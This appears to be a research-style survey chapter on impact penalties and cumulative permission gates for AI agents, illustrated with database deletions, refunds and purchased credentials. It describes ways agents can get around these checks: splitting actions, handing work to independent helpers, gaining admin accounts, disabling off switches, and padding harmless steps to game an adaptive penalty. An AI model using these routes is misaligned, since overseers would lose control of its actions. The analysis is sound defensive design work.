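Most impact penalties accumulate as the agent acts, so dividing a large change into small ones does not make it free. A gate that applies a separate limit to each action has no such protection. Suppose that deleted records are gone for good, that nothing else changes, and that each penalty uses the stepwise baseline with γ = 1. The table gives the total deviation for deleting the whole customer table in two ways, along with the decisions of a gate that allows up to 1,000 deleted records per command:

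| Safeguard | One deletion of 40,000 records | 400 deletions of 100 records |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the number of deleted records | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Unreachability penalty | 1 | 400 |
| Relative reachability penalty | almost 1 | almost 1 |
| Gate with a limit per command | refuses | allows all 400 |

Unreachability assigns a penalty of 1 to every command that destroys anything, so it favours a single large command over several small ones, while the gate favours the small ones. An agent can benefit from this without intending to evade the gate, since software often deletes records in batches anyway. An agent that has just had a large deletion refused may well try a smaller one next.

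*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) recorded something close to this in a customer-service test. A customer asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, but the agent's role allowed at most $500 per call. The agent should have referred the request to someone with more authority. No refund above $500 went through, but nine within the limit did, even though the customer had not agreed to a partial refund. The researchers conclude that preventing these would take another rule, such as requiring a recorded acceptance from the customer or a manager's authorisation.

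Some designs combine a limit on each action with a running total. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), an action above a set level of impact needs a single-use approval tied to its exact details, while a separate budget adds up impact over many actions. 400 small deletions would eventually exhaust the budget, but until then no person would have to approve any of them, because each is below the level that requires approval.

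### Why cumulative charges remove the gain from splitting

Chen proves that an agent gains nothing by splitting an action if the gate calculates charges from a running total. Let E be the *exposure* so far within one budget boundary, such as the dollars an agent has refunded to one customer this week. A function Φ converts exposure into a cumulative charge. It never decreases, and Φ(0) = 0. The charge for the next action is the amount by which that action raises Φ:

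chargeₜ = Φ(Eₜ₊₁) − Φ(Eₜ)

For three actions in a row, the total is:

[Φ(E₁) − Φ(E₀)] + [Φ(E₂) − Φ(E₁)] + [Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₂)] = Φ(E₃) − Φ(E₀)

Every intermediate term appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the first and last remain. Mathematicians call this a *telescoping* sum. The same cancellation happens with any number of actions, so 400 small deletions incur exactly the same total penalty as one large deletion that produces the same exposure. This holds for any shape of Φ, so a designer can make Φ rise more steeply at high exposure, penalizing each further dollar more than the last, without giving the agent a reason to split a large action into small ones.

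This is why the relative reachability penalty in the table gives the same total both ways. The penalty for each deletion is the drop in the share of states that the agent can still reach, so these penalties are also differences between values of a single function.

A safety margin changes the result, because the gate adds it to every action. A margin of 49 adds 19,600 to the total for 400 deletions, but only 49 for one deletion. An agent is then penalized heavily for splitting its work, even if its software can only delete in batches, so it has a reason to prefer broad commands.

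### Where the proof fails

The proof depends on two assumptions. First, the gate must be able to measure exposure, attribute it to the right boundary and update the total before it calculates the penalty for the next action. Second, the agent's earlier actions must affect the likely loss only through total exposure and through outside circumstances that the agent cannot reset by splitting or renaming its actions.

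The database move breaks the assumption about total exposure if E only counts deleted records. Deleting the old table after checking the copy loses nothing and deleting it before making the copy loses everything, but the count is 40,000 in both cases. Chen acknowledges that when order matters in this way, an agent can reduce its total charge by choosing a favourable order.

In one test, Chen gave the gate the same refunds, messages and data changes in two different orders. The gate sorted the actions into a standard order before calculating the charge, which was 1,000 both times. Sorting prevents an agent from lowering the charge by rearranging a fixed set of actions, but it also means the charge can't reflect that a deletion is safe only after a copy.

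The result also applies only within one boundary. An agent can therefore gain by spreading its actions over several:

- **Time:** If the total returns to zero every Monday and the first $50 is free, a customer can receive $2,600 a year without any charge. A rolling window prevents the agent from issuing refunds on both sides of a reset, but a patient agent could still use the free allowance again later.
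- **Accounts:** If one person controls ten customer accounts, each account has its own free $50. The gate has to recognise that they belong together.
- **Categories:** If refunds and store credit have separate totals, the agent can give half of the money in each form. The gate has to link categories that have the same economic effect.

Chen lists similar rules for linking sessions, related parties, currencies and agents that act on another's behalf. Whoever designs the boundary must meet these rules, and the proof does not show that anyone can. A wider boundary catches more splitting, but it also makes unrelated tasks share a budget.

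### Ten coupons instead of one refund

Chen's refund test shows how a running total works and why it may not be enough. The cumulative charge is 1.5 times any exposure above $50:

Φ(E) = 1.5 · max(E − 50, 0)

A $500 refund therefore gets a penalty of 1.5 · 450 = 675, so a gate with a budget of 500 blocks it. An earlier version of the gate applied no penalty to payments of up to $50, regardless of how many came before. An agent could release the same $500 without penalty by issuing ten $50 coupons.

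With the running total, the first coupon is still free and each later one costs 75. This makes the total for all ten 675, as the proof requires. But if the gate prices and issues them one at a time, most of the money still goes out:

| Coupon | Total issued | Charge | Budget left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50 | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | $100 | 75 | 425 |
| 3 | $150 | 75 | 350 |
| 4 | $200 | 75 | 275 |
| 5 | $250 | 75 | 200 |
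| 6 | $300 | 75 | 125 |
| 7 | $350 | 75 | 50 |
| 8 | refused, still $350 | 75 needed | 50 |

The budget worked as intended here, since a single refund of $350 would also use 450 of the budget and go through. The problem is that the gate has partly carried out a payment it would have refused as a whole. Chen's gate therefore calculates how much of the budget the whole bundle would use before it issues any of the coupons.

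A gate can assess the combined impact of a bundle of actions only if it recognises that they belong together. If an agent proposes one coupon at a time without announcing the rest, the gate cannot add up their impact in advance, and seven coupons can still go out. Chen tested the rule on a prepared example with a fixed time limit, so the test does not show how well a gate would recognise bundles in ordinary work.

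Partial release can do more damage in a database. Suppose the gate lets the agent delete 1,000 records in total, and the agent works in batches of 100. The gate allows ten batches and refuses the eleventh, leaving 39,000 records in the old table. The company has then neither got rid of the table nor kept a complete backup.

### What tests of cumulative gates have found

*The Irreversibility Budget* simulated purchasing agents that shared a $250,000 limit on risk and had to keep each purchase below $50,000. When an attacker split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the separate limits let all of it through, and the resulting exposure was 3.9 times the shared limit. With a shared running total, only $459,000 went out, however finely the attacker divided the transfer.

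That is still almost a third of the transfer, for the same reason that seven coupons can go out. The gate counted each dollar paid as 52 cents against the budget, an estimate of the loss left after any recovery in a bad case. So a budget of $250,000 covers up to about $481,000 in payments.

The same study tested a circuit breaker, which stops all purchases once observed losses reach the limit. Losses ended at 1.03 times the limit when the breaker registered them immediately, but at 2.2 times the limit when they took 50 time steps to appear. When harm is delayed, a running total of actual losses is therefore a poor substitute for charging in advance.

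*FactGate* (2026) applies a cumulative limit to what an agent reads. In 36 runs, agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5 answered questions about a ten-row expense table. One control only checked whether each query stayed within the agent's department, and the other also counted how much information the agent had received so far. Under both, the agents first counted the rows and then tried to list them all. The cumulative gate's refusal added one step, did not reduce accuracy, and kept the agents from seeing rows they did not need. The result is encouraging for replanning after a refusal, though a ten-row table leaves little room for a long series of small requests.

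*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) examined recorded agent runs from two test collections, AgentDojo and STAC, and found that five of its rules reduced to checks on a single call. Other rules, such as one about where a payee's details came from, depended on earlier steps. A developer who tests a gate only on recordings like those for the five simpler rules could wrongly conclude that single-call checks are enough.

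*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer difference with a live agent based on an open-weight model. In 22 of 60 runs, the agent took steps that were each permitted but together went beyond what the user had consented to. A guard that checked only whether each step fitted the user's intent made no measurable difference, while one that considered the steps in combination eliminated the failures. The researchers designed the test around this weakness, so 22 in 60 is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in ordinary use.

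If the gate sends the decision to a person, that person needs the same history. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes an approval screen that shows the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier ones, with links to the events behind it. For the 400 deletions, such a screen could show that the next batch would bring the total to 40,000 records, while an ordinary prompt would show only the 100 records in that batch.

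### Violations that no single run reveals

A running total still covers only one run of the agent, and Pandey and colleagues prove that some violations cannot be found from a single run. In their example, a scheduling assistant may tell coworkers when its user is free, but must not let the reason for a busy slot influence what it offers. Suppose the assistant offers Tuesday when the busy slot is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when it is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days in both cases, so each offer is acceptable by itself. Someone would have to compare the two runs to see that the reason affected the offer.

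The rule requires any two runs with the same task and the same free slots to produce the same offer. A single run can't break this rule, because a violation requires two runs with different offers. A gate that never stops a compliant run therefore can't stop any single run, however accurate it is. A gate could instead refuse every offer made after the assistant has read the private details, but that would also block legitimate scheduling.

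Nine language models acting as judges almost always approved the individual steps in an example of this kind, but flagged the problem when they saw both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails that Pandey and colleagues surveyed compares runs in this way. A gate could do so by running the assistant again with the interview relabelled as an ordinary meeting. It would need many runs to distinguish a leak from random variation, because language models' answers vary by chance.

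## Gaining access and handing work to other agents

Suppose the agent creates an administrator account for itself while it moves the customer database. No customer record changes, billing still runs, and anyone with the right access can delete the account. But the agent can now do things it could not before, such as emptying the payroll table. A safeguard that checks for damage would find none, because the new account changes only what the agent is able to do.

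### Counting gains as well as losses

For both relative reachability and attainable utility, Krakovna and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the difference between the agent's abilities in the baseline, V(b), and its abilities now, V(s):

- **Decrease only:** max[V(b) − V(s), 0], which ignores gains.
- **Absolute:** |V(b) − V(s)|, which counts gains and losses alike.

Take three goals, each worth 1 unit for every step on which it holds, with a discount factor of 0.9:

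| Goal | Attainable without the account | Attainable with the account |
|---|---|---|
| The customer table is complete | 10 | 10 |
| The payroll table is empty | 0 | 9 |
| The website is offline | 0 | 9 |

The average decrease is 0, so a decrease-only penalty would ignore the new account. The average absolute change is 6.

This choice determined whether agents in one gridworld disabled an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before they reached their goal. With the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch under the decrease-only versions of relative reachability and attainable utility, but not under the absolute versions. This is probably because an idle agent gets switched off and can then achieve nothing, so disabling the switch only increases the agent's abilities relative to the baseline.

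With the starting-state baseline, no penalised agent disabled the switch, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues could not test the stepwise baseline here because their method of calculating rollouts did not suit this environment. They report that the difference between the two versions disappeared in another gridworld, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The absolute version therefore does not reliably keep an agent interruptible.

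An absolute measure also penalises useful gains. In the Vase experiment, every absolute measure paired with the inaction baseline led agents to undo their own rescue of the vase. In the database move, the agent needs write access to the new database before it can copy anything. An absolute measure would count this access in the same way as the administrator account, so a gate based only on the number could not distinguish them.

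### The SafeLife study

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested the absolute version of attainable utility in a much larger world, the game SafeLife. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. The agent earns reward for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green patterns do not affect its reward, so the researchers measured side effects by the damage to them. They compared the green cells at the end of each episode with how those cells would have developed without the agent.

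The penalty used a single extra goal, which nobody designed by hand. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number. The extra goal was to make that number high. The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal from different situations. For the last 3.9 million steps, it trained on the real task, with a penalty for any action that changed its ability to achieve the extra goal, compared with doing nothing.

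The table compares this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm and no penalty:

| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

The researchers also tried penalising every cell that differed from its starting state. This prevented more damage than the attainable utility penalty on two of the three tasks where little changed without the agent. When new cells appeared at random, however, the starting-state baseline failed again, because the agent wandered about and usually earned no reward.

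These agents faced the same levels in testing as in training. When every episode used a new level, the penalty's advantage shrank, and a version that kept the full task reward reduced side effects by about a fifth. The method was also sensitive to its settings. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the average reward from 30.9 to 12.1, and at a λ of 5 the agent stopped moving. Using eight extra goals instead of one reduced the reward to almost nothing, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more goals had helped in their earlier gridworlds.

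The study made it more plausible that a measure of an agent's abilities can limit damage without a list of what to protect. It is weaker evidence about administrator accounts, because the score measured damage to green patterns, not whether the agent gained power.

### Purchases that return new authority

Chen lists security permissions among the parts of the outside world that a gate should monitor. But creating an account only adds a row, so a gate that classed it as an additive write would allow it without a penalty.

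The actions that an account makes possible are also hard to price. Chen considers an operator who gives an agent one more irreversible power, and asks whether the insurer needs a larger reserve. If the reserve must cover the riskiest single action available, it grows only when the new power is riskier than every existing one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent can already drop the customer table, at a risk of 6,000. A new account then lets it empty the payroll table, at a risk of 4,000. The reserve stays at 6,000, although the agent could now do both. Chen therefore also prices the new power against its own safe default, which gives a charge above zero.

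A gate may miss new authority even when it checks a purchase carefully. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may spend $20 on a cloud computer with read-only access. The price, order and delivery receipt are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator credential and can send data to outside networks. They prove that checking the transaction alone cannot be reliable if the same record can accompany a harmless resource or a dangerous one, so the gate has to examine the resource itself.

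Money is a poor measure of authority in other ways too. An agent can sign up for four free workers under four names when its user meant to allow one. It can also get a refund while the credential it bought still works. If the gate limits only spending, an agent that reacts to refusals has a reason to choose free services, however much access they grant.

Zhu and Wang's design separates getting a resource from being able to use it:

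1. **Quarantine.** A broker, which is software outside the agent, receives the new account or credential and keeps it in a vault.
2. **Resolve.** The broker asks the provider what the resource actually permits, including its roles, network access and ability to create further agents. If it cannot establish an important detail, it assumes a safe upper limit or keeps the resource locked.
3. **Activate.** The broker checks the resource together with everything the agent already holds. A policy may allow reading confidential data or publishing to the web, for example, but not both.

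The agent receives a reference to the credential rather than the credential itself. The reference works only through the broker, which checks each use again. A refund makes room for another resource only after the provider confirms that the old one no longer works.

In the main evaluation, the design accepted all 20 legitimate cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones, across paid services, usage quotas, computers, credentials and new agents. Six simpler checks, such as checking only the price, accepted all 60 cases. The researchers had built the cases to pass those checks, so the comparison illustrates their argument but does not measure how often existing systems fail. In another test with real software containers on one machine, both legitimate cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones caused an unauthorised start. No language model chose the actions, and no cloud provider took part.

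Getting the necessary information may be the hardest part in practice. Zhu and Wang checked 32 published descriptions of payment, tool and agent interfaces for 39 details that activation requires. The description did not provide the detail in 1,230 of the 1,248 combinations. A company would therefore need a separate, reliable way to query each provider. The design also cannot handle a provider that gives the credential directly to the agent.

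### Helpers that escape the measure

An agent can also benefit from abilities that it doesn't hold itself. Stuart Armstrong raised this as an objection to attainable utility in a series of forum posts in 2020. The clearest example, in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, is a robot in a long corridor with a blue button at the far end. The robot's goal is for the button to be pressed. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters, and a robot that enters one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful.

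The penalty uses one extra goal, standing on a red button that no robot can reach on foot. The robot starts two moves from a teleporter and would need a third to teleport. With a discount factor of 0.9, its attainable utility for the red button is therefore 0.9³ = 0.729. Moving one step closer would raise this to 0.81. If the penalty is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor to stay two moves from a teleporter at all times, as the designer intended.

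Now suppose the robot can build a helper from parts lying nearby:

1. While it builds, its own fastest route to the red button is still to walk to a teleporter. Its attainable utility stays at 0.729, so it pays no penalty.
2. It switches the helper on and does nothing from then on. Under the stepwise baseline, doing nothing never incurs a penalty.
3. The helper enters a teleporter, gains the power that the penalty was meant to prevent, and presses the blue button.

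The penalty measures only what this robot could achieve, so the robot must give up control of its helper. If the helper obeyed orders, the robot could send it to the red button, and the robot's own attainable utility would rise.

In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong worked out which penalties an agent can evade like this:

| What the penalty limits | Stepwise inaction baseline | Inaction baseline |
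|---|---|---|
| Gains in the agent's own ability | evaded | mostly evaded |
| Losses of the agent's own ability | evaded | not evaded |
| Changes to chosen features of the world | evaded | not evaded |

With the inaction baseline, the usual form of relative reachability gives agents no reason to build helpers, because it penalizes only losses in reachability. But agents disabled the off switch under this form. Penalizing gains as well stopped them from doing that, but it gave them a reason to build helpers.

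Armstrong's results come from worked examples and mathematics, not from trained agents, and they assume an agent capable of designing a suitable helper. But Armstrong points out that an agent can evade such a penalty even without a helper, by restricting its own future actions. Naiff and Goel add that it could persuade a person to act for it. If the penalty instead measured what anyone could achieve, the agent could gain by keeping people from becoming more capable.

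### Helpers with budgets of their own

The objection is simpler for a gate that keeps a separate budget for each agent. Armstrong's robot had to release its helper, but an agent behind this gate can direct ten helpers and use all ten budgets. It may do this without intending to evade the gate, since *Bounded Agents* notes that agents commonly divide a task among helpers.

In Chen's refund example, one agent that refunds $500 incurs a charge of 675. If ten helpers refund $50 each and the gate counts them separately, the total charge is zero. Chen's proof about splitting does not rule this out, because each helper has its own budget boundary.

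Suppose an agent with a budget of 1,000 has used 300 and then starts two helpers. The total that the three can still use depends on the rule for delegation:

| Rule for helpers | Total still available |
|---|---|
| Each helper gets a fresh budget of 1,000 | 2,700 |
| Each helper inherits the 300 already used, then has a separate account | 2,100 |
| The agent lends helpers part of its remaining budget | 700 |
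| All three draw on one account | 700 |

*Bounded Agents* requires each helper to inherit at least the amount its parent has used. This rule supports a proof that the reach of any one action never grows as authority passes down a chain. The rule does not limit the total for helpers working in parallel unless they also share a running count.

*L3M* lets a parent agent lend to a helper from its remaining balance, refuses any loan larger than that balance, and returns the loan when the helper retires. For an impact budget, only the unused part should go back. Otherwise the parent could let one helper use up a loan of 700, retire that helper and lend the same 700 to another.

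*FactGate*, which limits how much data agents read, uses one account for a task and all its helpers. Giving a helper a narrower limit cannot increase the total for the group. A person has to approve every helper in the existing prototype, so it has not been tested with agents that delegate freely.

Even a correctly divided budget can be overspent when a message arrives late. Suppose a helper reserves 600 for a deletion and the database does not respond. The gate treats the deletion as failed and returns the 600, which the agent spends on another deletion. If the first deletion then goes through, the two have used 1,200 from a budget of 1,000. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore forbids returning budget merely because time has passed. The gate must confirm the outcome or treat the amount as permanently spent.

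### What a pooled budget has to observe

Chen proposes pooling everything under common control. The gate adds up the exposure E from all of an operator's agents, sessions and accounts, and calculates one charge from the total:

charge = Φ(E₁ + E₂ + … + Eₙ) − Φ(0)

The charge depends only on the sum, so an agent cannot lower it by dividing work among helpers. The charge for the ten $50 refunds is again 675. Chen also describes a stricter version that uses the larger of the pooled amount and the sum of the separate charges, in case the designer has set the pooled function too low.

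The proof assumes that the gate can recognise common control. Under Chen's definition, an operator cannot escape the pool by renaming an action or starting a new agent. Chen suggests enforcing this with audits.

Zhu and Wang use a similar pool for access. All permissions with the same issuer, ultimate controller and policy version count towards one limit. In one test, two permissions differed only in their identification number, and each allowed a resource that was acceptable alone. The gate refused the two together, so a new number did not create a new allowance. The design needs reliable records that link every alias to its controller, and it refuses when the link is unclear. It also needs every acquisition and later use to pass through the broker. A helper that runs on a rented computer with its own credentials would be outside the pool.

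Armstrong's example suggests that a gate should record who started each helper, rather than who controls it now. The robot's helper is dangerous because the robot no longer controls it, so a rule based on current control would miss it. *FactGate* writes both the original task and the immediate parent into each helper's signed permission. This record remains valid even if the parent stops giving instructions or shuts down.

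No such record exists when the helper is a person. Suppose the agent emails a colleague to say that the old customer table is no longer needed, and the colleague deletes it. The gate has only the email to check, because the deletion runs under the colleague's account and uses none of the agent's budget. The gate could refuse or escalate the email, but only if it predicts what the colleague will do in response.

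## Setting the limit

Even a safeguard that measured impact perfectly would need someone to choose a number, which is the scale λ for an impact penalty and a budget or threshold for a gate. If λ is too low, the agent does harm whenever the reward outweighs the penalty, and if it is too high, the agent stops doing its work. The effect is reversed for a gate's budget, where a high number permits harm and a low one blocks work.

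### Lowering the scale step by step

A designer could start with a λ so high that the agent does nothing, then lower it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this was safe, because nobody knows how fast to lower it. The agent might do nothing for a million steps, and the next step might skip the useful range and land in the dangerous one. Lindner and colleagues added that any fixed step size can cause this, and so can other common ways of tuning.

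The useful range of λ can be narrow, as the example of the robot carrying a box past a vase shows. In the original example, the direct route was worth 10 − 9λ, and the robot went round the vase for any λ between 0.2 and 2.25. Suppose the detour now reduces the reward by 5.5 instead of 1, making it worth 4.5 − 4λ. The robot then takes the detour only if λ is between 1.1 and 1.125. A designer who lowers λ in steps of 0.5 will see the robot stand still at 1.5 and break the vase at 1. If the detour reduces the reward by 6, no λ works, because the robot breaks the vase whenever it moves.

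Armstrong and Levinstein gave another reason there might be no safe range. People might report and discuss the fact that a powerful AI had acted at all, and the discussion might affect economic policy or the future of AI. An AI that could predict this would count every action as having a large impact, so it would have to do nothing or accept a large impact.

In a gridworld, a designer can safely find a good λ by trial and error, because the vases the agent breaks are virtual. Tuning an agent in the real world is dangerous when the first mistake does serious damage.

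### A budget that suddenly permits deletions

Chen found a similar jump when replaying 360 recorded database runs through the gate with different budgets:

| Budget | Runs with an irreversible deletion | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5,250 | 0% | 0 |
| 5,750 | 0% | 153.3 |
| 6,250 | 0% | 226.7 |
| 6,500 | 53.3% | 946.7 |
| 8,000 | 53.3% | 947.5 |

Raising the budget by 4%, from 6,250 to 6,500, quadrupled the mean loss. The cause is a single action, dropping a table, to which the gate assigns a penalty of about 6,400. An agent can't drop part of a table, so the gate blocks every such deletion at 6,250 and can allow one at 6,500. The smaller losses at 5,750 and 6,250 come from changes with lower penalties.

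With no gate, the three models caused mean losses of 988, 1,013 and 1,226, or about 1,075 overall. A budget of 6,500 therefore let through 88% of the loss. Even at 8,000, the gate prevented little of the loss, yet it let only 55% of charged actions run. Chen uses that share to measure how much of the requested authority the gate released.

The useful range, in which the gate allows some charged changes but no dropped tables, runs from somewhere above 5,500 to about 6,400. A company could easily miss this range by starting with a budget of 500 and doubling it each time employees complained about refusals. The budget would go from 4,000, which allows no charged action, to 8,000, which allows the agent to drop a table.

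A gate's designer has an advantage over Armstrong and Levinstein's designer, because a replay can reveal the jump without putting a real table at risk. The designer can also look for jumps in the list of charges, since the gate cannot allow an action until the budget covers its charge. A separate rule can then handle the actions with the largest charges. If every irreversible deletion needs a person's approval regardless of the budget, raising the budget to 8,000 no longer puts the customer table at risk.

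### Why a budget does not carry over to other work

Chen compared the databases with the simulated refund desk and with recorded customer-service runs from τ-bench, a public test of AI agents. The table shows the budget that releases half of the authority in each setting, and how that budget compares with the average amount needed to allow everything:

| Setting | Budget that releases half | As a share of the average full amount | Authority released with a budget of 500 |
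|---|---|---|---|
| Refund desk | 289 | 56% | 63–77% |
| Retail orders | 576 | 144% | 45% |
| Airline bookings | 1,014 | 98% | 4% |
| Databases | 6,457 | 67% | none |

The budget for databases is 22 times the budget for refunds. (One passage of Chen's paper puts the database figure above 8,000, but 6,457 fits the finding that a budget of 8,000 released 55%.) If a company found 500 to be a sensible limit at its refund desk and used the same limit for databases, it would stop all charged database work. Setting the budget at a fixed share of the full amount would not solve this, because the share that releases half of the authority varies from 56% to 144%.

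The settings also differ in how abruptly authority increases with the budget. On the airline tasks, the estimated loss rose from 25 to 356 between budgets of 500 and 750, when the gate began to allow bookings. Authority increased more gradually at the refund desk, where a budget of 700 released 77% of the authority with a mean loss of $147. A fixed cap on each action released about 75% with a mean loss of $287. This suggests that a budget can do better than a fixed cap when no single action dominates.

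Chen argues that the order of the four settings reflects how hard their most serious actions are to reverse. That is plausible, but the charges also depend on the losses Chen assumed. A company with good backups might need a much smaller budget for its databases.

### Adjusting the scale after each loss

Instead of choosing λ in advance, a designer can choose an acceptable rate of harm and let software adjust λ to match it. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, call their version of this Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step it works as follows:

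1. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U for its usefulness. The options always include a default action a₀, such as doing nothing.
2. Several overseers, which can be weaker language models or simple rules, give each action their own scores, written qᵢ.
3. The system calculates each action's penalty by adding up how far the overseers' scores differ from their scores for the default: Δ(a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|
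4. It runs the action with the highest value of U(a) − λₜ · Δ(a).
5. It observes the resulting loss ℓₜ, a number from 0 to 1, and updates the scale: λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η · (ℓₜ − α)

Here α is the target for the average loss, and η controls the size of each adjustment. A loss above the target raises λ, and a loss below it lowers λ.

The penalty has the same form as the attainable utility penalty, but uses overseers' scores instead of the agent's ability to achieve extra goals. The system applies it only when choosing which action to run, much as a gate would, and the agent does not train on it. Unlike a gate that receives one action and one impact number, the system can take into account how useful each action is and what the alternatives are, so it could break eggs to make an omelette and still walk round a vase.

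### Three updates by hand

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent often has to switch websites to new databases. It has three options each time. It can switch at once and risk losing recent corrections, copy the corrections before switching, or draft the change for a person, which is the default. Two overseers score the options:

| Option | Usefulness U | Overseers' scores | Penalty Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
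| Switch at once | 0.90 | 0.5 and 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Copy corrections first | 0.65 | 0.8 and 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Draft the change | 0.20 | 0.9 and 0.8 | 0 |

The target α is 0.1, η is 1, and λ starts at 0. Switching at once always causes a loss of 1, and the other options cause none. The first three updates are:

| Step | λ | Switch at once | Copy first | Draft | Loss | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
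| 1 | 0 | **0.90** | 0.65 | 0.20 | 1 | 0 + (1 − 0.1) = 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | **0.47** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.9 + (0 − 0.1) = 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.26 | **0.49** | 0.20 | 0 | 0.8 + (0 − 0.1) = 0.7 |

Bold type marks the option the system runs. After one loss, the system copies the corrections first, but λ then falls by 0.1 after every harmless step. At step 7, λ is 0.4 and switching at once scores higher again, 0.58 to 0.57. The new loss raises λ to 1.3. After that, the system makes nine careful switches for every careless one, which is exactly the 10% target.

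The system therefore treats the target as an allowance to use up. If the harmful option offers enough reward, λ keeps falling until the harm happens again, even though a λ of 0.5 would have prevented it every time. A designer who knew this could fix λ at 0.5. The method is more useful when the right value is unknown or keeps changing.

### The bound on average loss

Adding up all the updates gives the average loss over the first t + 1 steps:

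average loss = α + (λₜ₊₁ − λ₀) / (η · (t + 1))

Overman and Bayati show that λ cannot grow indefinitely. Above some value λ̄, the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the system always chooses the default. They assume that the default causes no loss, which means λ then starts to fall. It can therefore never exceed λ̄ by more than one step of size η, and:

average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / (t + 1)

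In the example, λ̄ is 2.25, the point at which even copying the corrections first is no better than drafting the change. The bound is 13.25% after 100 steps and about 10.3% after 1,000. It holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose, and nobody has to know λ̄ in advance. This answers part of Armstrong and Levinstein's worry, because a step into the dangerous range leads to a correction, although only after the harm has occurred.

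The proof also requires the overseers to score every action other than the default differently from the default. If a harmful action gets exactly the same scores as the default, its penalty is zero and no λ can prevent it. λ must be larger when a harmful action's scores are closer to the default's.

### How the method performed

Overman and Bayati tested the method on text-based adventure games in which a player can gain by lying, stealing or hurting people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the moves, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for concerns such as honesty and fairness. A violation counted only if the player could have avoided it. Each result averages ten runs of 100 steps:

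| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

The violation rates followed the targets fairly closely. The two 5% runs ended slightly above target, but within the bound for a run this short. With a 15% target, the agent lost no reward in the first game and about a fifth of its reward in the second.

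In these games, the system had information that a permission gate would rarely have. A language model labelled the violations in every option, and the option with the fewest was the default. The system therefore had a safe action identified before each move and received immediate feedback on whether its choice had caused a violation.

On 300 code-repair tasks, safety cost much more:

| Setting | Violations | Tasks solved |
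|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

With a target of 10%, the agent solved only slightly more tasks than with the default alone, and about half as many as without a penalty. One possible reason is that the penalty counts differences in both directions, so an action that the overseers consider better than the default is penalized as much as one they consider worse by the same amount.

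Overman and Bayati also compared the method with a fixed λ in a gridworld where an agent crosses land whose animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. At nearly equal violation rates of about 22.5%, the adjustable version earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for a fixed λ of 0.2. In a sample winter run, the fixed version waited up to 33 steps in one place because it was as cautious as in summer. The adjustable version moved more freely but did more harm that winter, 55 units compared with 19.

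### What an average rate leaves out

The method can respond only to observed losses. If each loss can take up to D steps to appear, the bound increases by D/(t + 1). In the database example, a delay of 200 steps would raise the bound after 1,000 steps from 10.3% to 30.3%. Random errors in the observed losses tend to cancel over time, but a judge that consistently misses harm raises the true rate permanently.

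The assumption of a harmless default matters more here than for an ordinary gate. If the default leaves billing off, so customers receive no invoices, each loss raises λ and makes the system choose that default more often.

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that limiting the average rate of violations is a poor safeguard against rare catastrophes. A target of 1% permits about ten violations in 1,000 actions. If the designer counts every violation as a loss of 1, overwriting a postcode raises λ as much as erasing the only copy of the customer table. Chen's budget limits the total predicted loss, so it can refuse a single action with a very large predicted loss that a limit on the average would allow. A company could use both, with a budget for severe losses and an adjustable λ for frequent small ones.

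An agent could also exploit the adjustments to λ. With a target of 10%, nine harmless steps lower λ by as much as one violation raises it. An agent trained behind this system could learn to add nine pointless lookups for every harmful change, and its average would still meet the target. It could also exaggerate the usefulness of its preferred actions. Multiplying all the usefulness scores by ten would multiply λ̄ by ten, so the system might need many more losses before it became cautious enough. Counting only actions that change something would stop the lookups from lowering λ, and having someone else score usefulness would prevent the exaggeration.

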